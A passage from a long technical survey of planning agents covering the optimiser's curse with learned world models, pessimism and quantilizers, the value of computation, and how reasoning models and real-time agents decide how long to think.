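−∇C_pred(*a*) = −∇C_true(*a*) + ∇ε(*a*).

The first term on the right improves the real plan, while the second increases how much the model overestimates it. The search uses only their sum. Once small changes can do little to improve the real plan, the second term can dominate.

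The size of the second term depends on how quickly the error changes as the actions change, and even a small error can change quickly. An error of 0.01 × sin(1,000*a*) never exceeds 0.01, but its slope can reach 10. It would hardly matter when comparing two given plans, but it could determine the direction of a gradient step. An error of 50 points that is the same for every plan changes neither the search nor the ranking.

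To test how well the model compares plans, the researchers gave it eight candidates from each of three sources in 300 situations. A random pick would be the best of eight 12.5% of the time.

| Source of the eight plans | Best plan picked | Executed error of the pick | Average optimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | 12.0% | 24.3 | 17.4 |
| Recorded action sequences | 27.0% | 30.1 | 1.9 |
| Network trained to propose plans | 22.0% | 23.0 | 1.2 |

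The model ranked recorded sequences much better than chance but could not rank the plans produced by its own search. This may be partly because eight plans optimised for the same subgoal may be close in quality and therefore hard to rank. That does not explain the large difference in optimism as easily. Although the model ranked the recorded sequences most accurately, they led to the worst outcome because the researchers had retrieved them for their similar starting points without regard to the goal. An agent therefore needs good candidates as well as a predictor that can rank them.

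The problem was also visible in the subgoals. On 24 of 50 tasks, the robot succeeded in some runs and failed in others, depending on the random numbers used in the search. On these tasks, 2.3% of the highest-level subgoals in failed runs appeared to lie inside a wall, compared with 0.9% in successful runs.

*pico-WAM* (Pandya, 2026) found a similar gap in a planner that uses no gradients. The task was to push a T-shaped block onto a target. The planner took one plan from a network trained to imitate demonstrations, added random variations to make 256 candidates, and picked the one with the best predicted outcome. Even with the better of two training sets, the selected plans were predicted to make 10.9 pixels of progress but made only 1.2. This planner is closer to the case the curse describes, choosing the best of many noisy estimates, although its candidates were also variations on a learned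 plan.

When a perfect simulator replaced the learned model for scoring, while the learned components still generated the proposals, coverage rose by 12.2 percentage points, with gains in all 15 training runs. Using exact simulator states to generate the proposals, while keeping the learned scoring, brought no detectable gain. Scoring errors were therefore a real bottleneck for this planner. With a model trained only on demonstrations, coverage was 44% with planning and 72% when the same network acted without it.

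### How accurate a predictor must be

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an imperfect predictor can be safe to optimise. It calls a model exploitable if the model ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to their real values. The paper proves that if an agent can make any small change to the action probabilities of some policy, a model must either rank every pair of policies correctly or reverse at least one, unless it rates all policies as equally good. A model that fails to distinguish some policies of different value, but does distinguish others, therefore also reverses a pair. Considering only nearly optimal policies does not avoid the problem.

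The theorem is less alarming than it sounds, since a reversal between two policies of almost equal value counts as exploitation. It also covers only worlds with finitely many states and actions. The researchers therefore derive a second result that ignores reversals up to a chosen size ε. Let each step's reward lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states for any state and action. Reversals larger than ε cannot occur if the agent's effective look-ahead is at most

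H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

If each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ, the effective look-ahead is 1/(1 − γ) steps. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the safe look-ahead is 11 steps. Making the model a hundred times more accurate extends it only to 101 steps. The guarantee is also hard to use with a learned model, because δ is the worst error over all states and actions, including those absent from the data.

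### Penalising uncertain predictions

An agent can subtract a penalty from the score of any action whose consequences it is unsure of. If the penalty is one standard error, plan A's score of 80 ± 20 becomes 60 and plan B's score of 70 ± 5 becomes 65, so the agent picks B, as it did after shrinking. MOReL, a method from 2020, builds the penalty into the world model by sending a simulation into a permanent low-reward state whenever an action leads somewhere the model is too uncertain about. Robust planning scores each plan by its worst outcome among all the models the agent considers possible.

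The penalty only works if the predictor's uncertainty is high where its errors are large. A common way to estimate uncertainty is to train several models and measure how much their predictions differ, but models trained on the same data can make the same mistake. Ha and Schmidhuber thought uncertainty estimates helped only to some extent. They instead raised the temperature, which made the simulated game more random and the model's flaws harder to exploit. Too much randomness made the simulated game too hard to learn from, and they needed scores from the real game to find a good setting.

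Pessimism also makes the agent avoid good actions that are merely unfamiliar, so it may never learn that they are safe, like an agent with a dogmatic prior. Methods designed for exploration instead give uncertain actions a bonus.

### Staying close to the data

CriticJEPA's own remedy is to restrict where the search can go. A separate network learns from recorded behaviour to propose plans for a given state and goal, and the unchanged world model picks the best of them. The planner can then improve each proposal by a few gradient steps, with a penalty on the squared distance from the original proposal. Across three trained models, success in the maze was as follows:

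| Planner | Success | Computation per episode, in trillions of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 90 gradient steps from random plans | 67.6% | 131.0 |
| One proposal, no comparison | 44.7% | 0.25 |
| Best of many proposals | 78.7% | 1.62 |
| Fewer proposals, 5 gradient steps each | 89.1% | 5.11 |

In a test on one of these models, success peaked at 94.7% after two gradient steps and was about 91% after ten or twenty. On one version of a task with a robot arm and a cube, the five gradient steps lowered success from 100% to 92.0%, though the planner that used them also compared fewer proposals.

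The method needs recorded behaviour that already contains something close to a good plan, and a new proposal network for each world model. Pandya's results suggest that collecting data on the actions a planner might try could also help. When he added simulated outcomes of randomly altered actions to the training data, the planner's coverage rose from 44% to 78%. This required a simulator that could restart from any recorded state. A network trained only to imitate the demonstrations also reached 78%. In a separate door-opening task, planning succeeded in 88.2% of trials and imitation in 98.6%.

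Developers of language models often use a similar restriction. They train a model to earn reward but penalise its divergence from a base model that imitates human text. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio of the trained model's probability to the base model's. If an agent always takes an action that the base model gives probability *p*, the divergence is ln(1/*p*).

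*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen et al., 2024) argues that this may not be enough when the base model is a Bayesian imitator, which predicts what a trusted person would do by averaging over many hypotheses. In an unfamiliar situation, the imitator cannot rule out every strange hypothesis, so it gives some probability to actions the person would never take. Suppose it gives one such action a probability of 1 in 1,000. A policy that always takes that action would diverge infinitely from the person's real behaviour but only by about 6.9 nats from the imitator's predictions, so a large enough predicted reward will outweigh the penalty.

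Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator instead. It gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any sufficiently plausible hypothesis. If one such hypothesis assigns zero probability to the person taking an action, the agent may not take it. They prove that a cautious enough setting makes this restriction at least as strong as one based on the trusted person's actual policy. But the lowest probabilities may add up to less than 1, and sometimes no policy stays close to them. The agent then has to ask a human for help. Cohen and others had earlier proved that such requests become rare as the imitator learns, though a person must still be available to answer them.

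CriticJEPA's success with ordinary proposals does not refute this argument, because its planner made only a few small changes to each plan. Cohen and colleagues are concerned with an optimiser strong enough to find the imitator's rare mistakes. Limiting the search can itself be a safeguard, but it works only while the limit holds and gives no protection if the base model already proposes the harmful action.

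### Sampling instead of maximising

In 2016, the AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a different way to limit optimisation. Her agent, called a *quantilizer*, starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a competent person might take. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction *q* of the distribution and picks at random from that fraction. With *q* = 0.01, it picks from the best 1%.

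A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/*q* times as likely as it is in the trusted distribution, so expected harm can rise by at most that factor, whatever mistakes the predictor makes. If choices drawn from the trusted distribution lead to a disaster once in 100,000 times, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 causes one at most once in 1,000. A maximiser would take the disastrous action every time if its predictor overrated that action enough to rank it first.

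The quantilizer's estimates are still too optimistic. When all actions are truly worth 0 and errors are normal, the best-scoring tenth has an average estimate of 1.75*s*, but this figure does not keep growing as the agent considers more candidates. The agent will rarely find an excellent action that the trusted distribution almost never produces. Making *q* smaller improves its chances but weakens the guarantee. Repeated choices also weaken the guarantee, because two choices at *q* = 0.01 can make a particular pair of actions 10,000 times as likely. The trusted distribution must also make harmful actions extremely unlikely, because if a Bayesian imitator gives one a probability of 1 in 1,000, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 may take it 10% of the time.

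### Aiming for a target

An agent can also aim for a particular expected utility instead of the highest one. At a 0.45 chance of heavy rain, the reservoir agent's expected utilities are 68 for opening the gate, 65.5 for half-opening it and 55 for holding. To reach an expected utility of 60, it can open with probability 0.38 and otherwise hold, or half-open with probability 0.48 and otherwise hold. If the predictor is accurate, the agent can achieve any target between the lowest and highest expected utilities available to it. Over several steps, it revises the target after each observation so that the revised targets, averaged over all possible observations, equal the previous target.

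Usually many policies meet a target, so a designer can add other criteria for choosing among them, such as changing as little as possible. Without such criteria, the agent may meet its target in a terrible way. An agent told to leave the reservoir half full on average could toss a coin to decide whether to drain it or let it overflow. A target of "at least 60" is no safer by itself, because the maximising action also satisfies it.

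A target limits the optimiser's curse as well. If all actions are truly worth 0 and the agent picks one whose estimate is *s*, it overestimates that action by *s*, whether it has 100 candidates or 1,000. Ben-Haim describes a version in which the agent sets a minimum acceptable value and picks the action whose estimate could be too high by the most standard errors and still leave the true value at or above that minimum. With a minimum of 60, plan A (80 ± 20) has a margin of one standard error and plan B (70 ± 5) has a margin of two, so the agent picks B. With a minimum of 75, only A qualifies, although its estimate is much less reliable. If the target is higher than any action can achieve, only an action the predictor overrates will appear to meet it.

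## When to stop predicting and act

The world keeps changing while an agent works out what its actions would lead to, so the agent should keep predicting only if it expects the benefit of a better choice to outweigh the harm from the delay. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, 2015) treats thinking as an action with consequences of its own. For example, a drone either falls or uses energy to stay where it is while it plans, and a Mars rover must choose what to do as a sandstorm approaches.

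### The value of a computation

The British mathematician I. J. Good distinguished two kinds of rationality in 1952. Type I rationality follows the axioms of decision theory and ignores the time and effort that reasoning takes, while type II takes them into account. Good later applied the idea to programs that search for moves in games. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) applied it to medical decisions, and Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed it into a general theory of how to choose which computations to perform.

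The *value of computation* is the expected gain in utility from computing further before acting, minus the cost of doing so. For a computation *c*,

VOC(*c*) = E[max EU′(*a*)] − max EU(*a*) − cost(*c*).

Here EU(*a*) is the score of action *a* under the current forecast, and EU′(*a*) is its score under the forecast that computation *c* would return. The agent doesn't know that forecast yet, so it averages over the possible ones. It runs the computation with the highest value and acts as soon as no computation has a positive value.

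At noon, the reservoir agent puts the chance of heavy rain at 0.30, and its best action, holding, has an expected utility of 70. Suppose a longer run of the predictor would revise the forecast to 0.7 with probability 1/3 or to 0.1 with probability 2/3. The agent would open the gate at 0.7, for an expected utility of 78, and hold at 0.1, for 90. The average is 1/3 × 78 + 2/3 × 90 = 86, which is 16 more than holding now. The agent should therefore make the run if the delay would lower utility by 5, but hold at once if it would lower utility by 20.

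All 16 points come from the one-in-three chance that the forecast rises to 0.7. Holding would then be worth only 30, so opening the gate gains 48 points, and a third of 48 is 16. If the forecast falls to 0.1, the agent does what it would have done without the run and gains nothing from it.

A run that cannot change the choice is therefore worth nothing, however much accuracy it adds. Suppose the forecast stands at 0.70 and a longer run would move it to 0.98 or 0.42 with equal probability. Opening the gate scores higher than half-opening it or holding whenever the forecast is above 0.40, so the agent would open it in both cases. Opening would score 89.2 or 66.8, which averages 78, the same as without the run. Yet this run improves the forecast about as much as the useful one did, since each cuts the expected squared error from 0.21 to about 0.13.

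In both examples, the possible new forecasts average out to the present one, as a consistent predictor's forecasts must. When this holds, computation that takes no time or other resources never lowers expected utility, because the agent can always keep its original choice. In tests by Yamin and colleagues, language models' forecasts usually broke this averaging rule, so an agent that relied on them could badly misjudge the value of further computation.

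Horvitz and colleagues also define a ceiling, the value of perfect computation, as the expected gain from instantly learning what the predictor would return if it ran to the end. If the longer run in the first example is the complete one, this ceiling is 16. An agent that knew the weather itself would earn 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 100 = 97 on average, a gain of 27. More computing can't provide the remaining 11 points if the agent's evidence doesn't settle whether it will rain heavily.

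Delay rarely lowers utility by a fixed amount. Suppose the longer run makes the agent open the gate late, which lowers the utility of opening in heavy rain from 90 to 80 and changes nothing else. The delay then matters only if the run returns 0.7 and heavy rain follows, so it lowers expected utility by 1/3 × 0.7 × 10, or about 2.3 points. It also raises the forecast needed to favor opening over half-opening from 0.40 to 0.50, because if *p* is the chance of heavy rain, opening late has an expected utility of 50 + 30*p*, while half-opening still has 70 − 10*p*.

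### Predictions that improve with time

An agent can compare acting now with computing for another minute only if its predictor already has an answer. An *anytime algorithm* has an answer ready whenever the agent stops it, and its answers tend to improve with time. Averaging rollouts is one example. Quadrupling the number of rollouts halves the standard error, so each extra rollout helps less than the one before. Game-playing programs often search one move ahead, then two, then three, and keep the best move from the last search they finished.

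A designer can also turn a predictor that must be given its time limit in advance into an anytime algorithm, by running it for one second, then two, then four, and so on. If the agent interrupts this series at any point after the first second, the last completed run will have taken more than a quarter of the total time used.

With an anytime algorithm, the agent should continue as long as the expected utility of its best action rises faster than the cost of waiting. Suppose that after *t* minutes of computing the best action is worth, on average,

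V(*t*) = 70 + 20 × (1 − e^(−*t*/10)),

and that each minute costs 0.5 points. V rises by 2e^(−*t*/10) points per minute, a rate that falls to 0.5 after about 14 minutes. By then the agent has gained 15 points and paid 7, and it should act.

*Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty* (Horvitz and Rutledge, 1991) describes a program called Protos that applied such a rule to simplified medical emergencies. Protos computed a lower and an upper bound on the probability of a disease, and the bounds tightened as it ran. It estimated the value of each further step before taking it, and stopped when the estimate was zero or negative. To measure the harm of delay, the researchers ask what risk of instant, painless death a person would accept in exchange for an immediate cure. The accepted risk rises as treatment comes later.

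In one case, a patient with very low blood pressure had either heart failure or too little blood. Doctors remove fluid to treat heart failure and add it to treat low blood volume, and the wrong choice can kill. Protos computed for 115 seconds and recommended treating heart failure. By then the lower bound had crossed the decision threshold, so further computation could not have changed the recommendation.

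The researchers then lowered the patient's blood pressure, which made the utility of treating heart failure decay as e^(−0.008*t*) instead of e^(−0.001*t*), with *t* in seconds. Protos now made the same recommendation after 30 seconds, before the bounds were tight enough to determine the best action. At the faster rate, treatment keeps 79% of its original utility if it begins after 30 seconds, but only 40% if it begins after 115 seconds.

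Horvitz and Rutledge found that it was often best to act after a small fraction of the full analysis. Their examples illustrate how the rule behaves but are too few to measure how much it improves decisions. Other algorithms could also have finished the full analysis of these networks faster than Protos's gradual method.

### Deciding how long to think

Estimating the value of a computation also takes computation and time. Lin proves that finding the best policy for when to think and when to act is at most polynomially harder than the original planning problem. But finding that policy still takes longer than solving the original problem, and the agent may have to solve the original problem just to set up the new one. The agent would then have to decide how long to spend deciding how long to think, and so on without end.

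Working systems avoid the regress by using a rule that takes little computation, without checking whether it is the best one. The usual rule is to estimate the value of each computation as if the agent would act right after it. Protos used this rule, and its estimates included the short time needed to apply it. But evaluating computations one at a time can make an agent stop too early when only several together would change its choice.

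Suppose the reservoir agent's forecast is 0.10, so holding is worth 90. A first run would move the forecast to 0.20 or to 0 with equal probability. At 0.20, a second run would move it to 0.80 with probability 1/4 or to 0 with probability 3/4. Each run reduces utility by 2 points. The first run cannot change the choice, because the agent holds at both 0.20 and 0, so the run has a value of −2 under the rule and the agent stops. But at 0.20 the second run would raise the expected utility, before subtracting the 2 points, from 80 to 1/4 × 82 + 3/4 × 100 = 95.5. An agent that plans both runs gains 7.75 points on average from better choices and loses 3 on average to the runs, because it needs the second run only half the time.

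*Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an emergency manager who uses slow simulations to decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado. One simulation may not be enough to rule out an evacuation safely, but two could be.

An agent that considers only one more piece of evidence at a time can stop too early, as a small prediction task shows. The agent predicts which of two outcomes will happen, gaining 1 point if it is right and losing 1 if it is wrong. Each piece of evidence it gathers also lowers its score. If it starts with no idea how likely either outcome is, one piece of evidence gives its prediction a 2/3 chance of being right. A second piece can't improve that chance, because it either agrees with the first or produces a tie. The agent therefore stops, even though two more pieces would raise the chance to 0.70.

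The one-at-a-time estimate is too low and the value of perfect information is too high, so Callaway and colleagues had a program learn how to weight the two. Where the best policy gathers more than one piece of evidence, the learned policy earned 20% more on average than the one-at-a-time rule. It never fell more than about 5% below the best possible result, which they could calculate because the task was so small.

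The same rule can keep an agent thinking for too long. Horvitz and Rutledge saw cases in which every next step looked worthwhile even though the expected utility kept falling. Sometimes a faster decay made Protos deliberate longer, because the decision threshold moved with the bounds. Horvitz and Rutledge responded by having Protos look two or more steps ahead.

Conitzer and Sandholm's *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* proves that three of these problems are hard. Dividing thinking time among several tasks, when the agent knows exactly how much each will benefit, is NP-complete. This means that no known method solves every large case quickly, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Choosing which action to evaluate next is NP-hard, so it is at least as difficult. Choosing which tests to run to find out the state of the world is PSPACE-hard, which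 computer scientists believe is harder still.

In the example of the first problem, a newspaper company has until 5 a.m. to improve its delivery routes in three cities. With five hours of computing, the company can save at most 2.5 units, by spending three hours on the first city and two on the second. With six hours, it can save 4 units by spending all six on the third city. The company therefore cannot find the best six-hour plan by adding an hour to the best five-hour plan.

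The first problem becomes easy if each additional hour on a task brings less improvement than the hour before. Conitzer and Sandholm point out that this condition often doesn't hold, because many algorithms produce no improvement while they set up, and some start to improve again after switching methods.

Hardness results of this kind rule out a fast method that is always exact, but good approximations may still be possible. In *Effort Allocation for Deadline-Aware Task and Motion Planning*, Sung, Shperberg and colleagues (2024) studied robots that must find a plan and carry it out before a deadline, for example to catch a bus that leaves in 30 minutes. They proved that dividing the planning effort is also NP-hard in this setting, but in their experiments a simple approximation did almost as well as a much slower search and took very little computing time.

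### The best program for the machine

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, propose to stop asking for the best action, or even for the best computation, at each moment. They distinguish four standards:

| Standard | What the agent must do |
|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | always take the action with the highest expected utility, with no time lost |
| Calculative rationality | eventually return the action that was best when it began to think |
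| Metalevel rationality | choose the best combination of computations and action for each decision |
| Bounded optimality | run the best program its machine can run in its environment |

No real agent can meet the first standard, because choosing takes time. The second permits a chess program that finds the right move but takes 10^50 times too long. The third leads into the regress. Bounded optimality avoids it by changing what the designer optimises. If *M* is the machine and *E* the environment, the designer looks for the program

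*l** = arg max V(*l*, *M*, *E*),

where *l* ranges over the programs that *M* can run, and V is the expected utility of everything that happens when *M* runs *l* in *E*. A program that thinks for too long scores badly because the environment moves on without it. Time spent deciding what to compute counts in the same way as all other running time. In AIXItl, by contrast, the time limit applies to the candidate programs but not to the agent that runs them all.

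The difficulty now falls on the designer, who has to search an enormous set of programs before the agent starts. Russell and Subramanian show how to find the best program for a simple class of machines, and illustrate the method with an automated mail-sorting facility. For harder cases they define a weaker goal, which is to find a program that matches the best one when run on a machine faster by some constant factor. The doubling schedule described earlier comes close to this goal for a single prediction with an unknown deadline. On a machine four times as fast, its last completed run does at least as much work as a single run planned for the exact deadline.

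The best program for a given machine may not use the decision loop. Suppose the reservoir agent's only evidence is the barometer. If the barometer falls, the forecast is 0.45 and the agent opens the gate. If it doesn't, the forecast is about 0.11 and the agent holds. The one-line rule "open if the barometer falls, otherwise hold" produces the same behaviour without predicting anything. On a machine slow enough for the loop's delay to matter, the rule is better.

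Russell and Subramanian believe that calculatively rational designs may be a poor starting point for finding bounded-optimal programs, though they say they have not proved it. They also agree with the philosopher Daniel Dennett that the best procedure may be neither elegant nor illuminating.

The loop is most worth keeping when situations vary too much for anyone to write a rule for each, as in chess, where no table could hold a reply to every position. The reservoir rule also fails as soon as the town changes its utilities or builds a second dam, while the loop needs only a new utility function or a new predictor. If the designer is optimising for an environment that includes such changes, the best program will probably contain some form of prediction, perhaps alongside fixed rules for common or urgent cases. Expected utility remains the standard for judging the program, even if the program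 never calculates it.

### Language models that decide how long to reason

Many current language models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer or act. How long they take depends mainly on the chain's length in tokens (words or pieces of words).

De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, turned the value of computation into a training signal. They scored each chain of reasoning as

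ln P(correct answer | question, chain) − ln P(correct answer | question) − γ × length,

where the probabilities come from the model itself and γ sets the price of a token. The researchers generated four chains per question, kept those that scored above the average for that question, trained the model on them and repeated the process five times.

These results are averages over several sets of questions on science, common sense, mathematics and logic. STaR, an earlier method, selects chains only by whether they lead to the right answer.

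| Model and training | Accuracy | Tokens of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, STaR | 47.4% | 223 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, value-of-computation score | 50.1% | 171 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, STaR | 61.9% | 215 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, value-of-computation score | 63.5% | 146 |

The differences in accuracy are within the margins of error, but the savings in tokens are clear. The trained models also wrote less on questions they could answer without reasoning. Still, the score differs from the value of computation. It rewards a chain that raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.6 to 0.9, even though the model's most likely answer was already right. Under the theory, that chain has no value, just like the run that left the gate open.

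Two methods from 2026 come closer to testing whether more reasoning would change the choice. *Settle* (2026) cuts off a finished chain of reasoning at successively later points and has the model give a short answer from each. It then trains the model to reason until the answer stops changing, and to stop there. The training doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so it can also teach a model to stop at a wrong one.

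In *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents*, Oh and Lee (2026) leave the reasoning model unchanged and add a small program, StreamStop, that reads the reasoning as it appears and decides when to end it. StreamStop learned from examples that compare the action the agent would take at each point with the action it takes after reasoning in full. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, it cut one model's reasoning tokens per task by 42% with a similar success rate. Because the action after full reasoning serves as the reference, StreamStop cannot learn when longer reasoning makes an action worse.

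In *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) cite studies in which longer chains of reasoning were often no more accurate than shorter ones, and sometimes less so. They argue that reasoning models already carry information about when to stop, but that the usual ways of generating text don't use it. Training with their method made models more accurate and more efficient on several mathematical benchmarks.

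A link between the length of a model's reasoning and its accuracy is hard to interpret because models write more on harder problems. Long chains can therefore have a poor record even if every extra token helps. As a cleaner test, *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) proposes giving the same model the same problem with randomly assigned limits on its reasoning. If accuracy rises with the limit, the extra reasoning helps on average, even if many long attempts still fail. The paper also notes that a person and a model could expect the same improvement from another step but value it differently, because the person has to weigh it against time and effort.

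An agent can also stop reasoning too soon. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) tested an agent with an explicit component for deciding what further work to do. With three leading models on four benchmarks, this agent beat agents without the component in every matched comparison at the main budget settings. It also used more of its budget, while the other agents often stopped improving. The gain may therefore come partly from doing more work and partly from choosing the work better.

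### Tests in which the world does not wait

In all these experiments, the environment does not change while the model reasons. A per-token charge penalizes longer reasoning, but the model loses no opportunities by taking longer.

Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, built three games that advance at a fixed rate. In Freeway the agent crosses a road with traffic, in Snake it collects apples that soon disappear, and in Overcooked it prepares meals with a partner. To make the results independent of hardware, the researchers measured time in tokens, and the game advanced one step for every 4,000 to 32,000 tokens the model wrote. If the agent had no action ready, the game applied a default, such as moving straight ahead.

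They compared three designs, mainly using the models DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. A reactive agent had to answer within each step. A planning agent reasoned for as long as it liked and then carried out a series of moves. The researchers' own design, AgileThinker, ran both at once, so that the fast model could read the slow model's unfinished reasoning. Scores run from 0 to 1 and average over the three games:

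| Agent | Easy games | Hard games | Slowest clock | Fastest clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive | 0.89 | 0.15 | not affected | not affected |
| Planning | not reported here | not reported here | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| AgileThinker | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.58 |

The planning agent failed under time pressure because it acted on what it had seen when it began to think. In one game of Snake, the snake kept moving while the agent reasoned about an old position, and the agent then steered it into a wall. The reactive agent acted in time but chased the nearest apple into a trap. A chain of reasoning is not automatically an anytime algorithm, which can give a usable answer whenever it is stopped. Cutting off R1's reasoning at the deadline scored 0.01, compared with 0.39 for the faster V3, because the interrupted R1 usually had no action to give.

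*Win Fast or Lose Slow* (2025) found a similar trade-off in simulated high-frequency trading and in the fighting game Street Fighter, where balancing speed and quality gave the best results. An agent can also save time by starting before the information arrives. *Accelerating Multi-modal LLM Gaming Performance via Input Prediction and Mishit Correction* (2025) does this, on the grounds that an agent can often predict its next observation.

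Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on real-time versions of Frogger and Snake. They made three changes to ordinary training. The game kept moving while the model reasoned, the model received new observations while it was reasoning, and the clock gradually sped up during training. The table shows the share of the available reward earned in Snake as they added the changes one by one. Fewer tokens per step mean more time pressure.

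| Training | 200 tokens per step | 100 tokens per step | 50 tokens per step | 50 tokens, unfamiliar task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game waits for the model | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Game keeps moving | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| New observations during reasoning | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Clock speeds up gradually | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

Across both games, the model trained in the ordinary way lost at least 97% of its reward under high time pressure. The model with all three changes lost 18% on familiar tasks and 31% on unfamiliar ones. Even at the fastest speeds, it did at least as well as a model trained to act without reasoning, so some reasoning was still worth the time it took.

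This training resembles the search for a bounded-optimal program more than it resembles Protos. The researchers rewarded the model for its results in a game that kept moving, and it learned from those rewards how much reasoning was useful. They never asked it to estimate the value of another token. The evidence comes from one small model and two simple games, and training ended at the game speed used in the test. An agent outside a game would often have to work out for itself how fast its surroundings are changing.

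## Dividing a fixed time budget

Suppose a deadline or a stopping rule gives the reservoir agent ten seconds to decide. It can spend them on scoring more actions, on scoring each action more carefully, on looking further ahead or on running a slower and better predictor. Roughly,

time = candidates × rollouts per candidate × look-ahead steps × time per step.

At 1 millisecond per step, an agent can simulate 10,000 steps in ten seconds, enough for 1,000 rollouts of 10 steps each. It could run 100 rollouts for each of 10 candidate actions, or 10 rollouts for each of 100.

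### More actions or more rollouts

Extra rollouts reduce the error that comes from chance. If the utility of a single rollout has standard deviation σ, the average utility of *n* independent rollouts has a standard error of σ/√*n*. With σ = 40, the standard error is 8 points after 25 rollouts and 4 points after 100, so halving the error takes four times as many rollouts.

Extra candidates improve the chance that a very good action is on the list. To compare the two, suppose the candidates' true values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. The best-scoring action's estimate then lies on average *m* × √(10² + 40²/*n*) above the mean, where *m* is 1.54 for 10 candidates and 2.51 for 100. Shrinking this estimate, as the correction for the optimiser's curse does, gives the action's expected true value. For 1,000 rollouts in total, the results are as follows:

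| Candidates | Rollouts each | Standard error | Winner's estimate | Winner's true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 4.0 | 16.6 | 14.3 |
| 40 | 25 | 8.0 | 27.7 | 16.9 |
| 100 | 10 | 12.6 | 40.4 | 15.6 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 40.0 | 133.6 | 7.9 |

Of these four options, 40 candidates works best. With 1,000 candidates the agent does worst, although its chosen action looks far better than in any other row. Noisier rollouts would favour a shorter list. An agent can also do better than an even split by simulating promising actions more often, as MC-AIXI-CTW did.

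The formula for time applies when the computer runs one step at a time. A graphics processor can run many rollouts at once, but the steps within each rollout must run in order, so doubling the look-ahead may add much more time than doubling the number of candidates.

### Better predictions or more of them

Averaging rollouts reduces only the error that comes from chance. Suppose chance makes the results of single rollouts vary with a standard deviation of 40 points. A fast predictor takes 1 millisecond per step, and its own errors vary between actions with a standard deviation of 5 points. A slower one takes 10 milliseconds per step, and its own errors have a standard deviation of 1 point. With one second per candidate action, the fast predictor completes 100 ten-step rollouts, for a total error of √(5² + 40²/100) = 6.4 points. The slow one completes 10, for a total error of 12.7 points.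 With ten seconds, the total error falls to 5.2 points for the fast predictor and 4.1 for the slow one. The slow predictor is better only if the agent has more than six seconds per candidate.

*HaM-World* (2026) compares a slower, more accurate world model for simulated robots with a faster one, TD-MPC2. In 600 situations, both models scored the same 64 action sequences from the same starting state. HaM-World picked the best sequence 33% of the time and TD-MPC2 15%, while a random pick would succeed 1.6% of the time. Planning a move took 25 milliseconds with HaM-World and 8 with TD-MPC2, partly because they use different search methods. The test shows that HaM-World picks better from the same set of sequences, but not which model would do better in the same time, when TD-MPC2 could score about three times as many.

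### How far to look ahead

A longer rollout can reveal consequences that a shorter one misses, but each predicted state is the starting point for the next prediction. Suppose every step adds an error of 0.1 and multiplies the error already present by *L*. After *k* steps the error is

0.1 × (*L*^*k* − 1) / (*L* − 1).

With *L* = 1.2, it is about 1 after 6 steps and 19 after 20. With *L* = 0.8, it never exceeds 0.5. But a predictor that shrinks differences may also shrink those between plans, until they all seem to lead to the same state and the planner has no basis for choosing among them.

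The best look-ahead minimizes the total of the two kinds of loss. Suppose that looking *H* steps ahead loses 60/*H* points because the agent ignores later consequences, and 0.6 × *H* points because of prediction errors. The total is lowest at 10 steps, where each loss is 6 points. If the loss from prediction errors were four times as large, the best look-ahead would be 5 steps. Jiang and colleagues showed in 2015 that when a model is estimated from limited data, the best planning horizon is shorter the less accurate the model is, even if the agent's performance is judged over a longer horizon.

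*HaM-World* includes a direct test of look-ahead. Its planner uses the cross-entropy method (CEM), which draws random plans, keeps the best-scoring ones and draws the next round of plans around them. It adds up the predicted rewards over 6 steps and an estimate of the final state's value, carries out the first action and plans again from a new observation. The researchers left the trained models unchanged and varied only the look-ahead. The table compares the results with those at 6 steps:

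| Task | Best look-ahead | Return at the best | Return at 20 steps | Planning time at 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole (swing a pole upright) | 12 | +8.0% | +4.8% | 4.6 times |
| Cheetah (run) | 14 | +6.4% | −8.8% | 3.3 times |
| Reacher (move an arm to a target) | 6 | 0 | −16.3% | 3.3 times |
| Finger (spin an object) | 6 | 0 | −85.8% | 3.2 times |

On three tasks, planning time grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of steps, as the formula predicts. The gains at 12 and 14 steps are little more than the usual variation between training runs, but the collapse on Finger is large.

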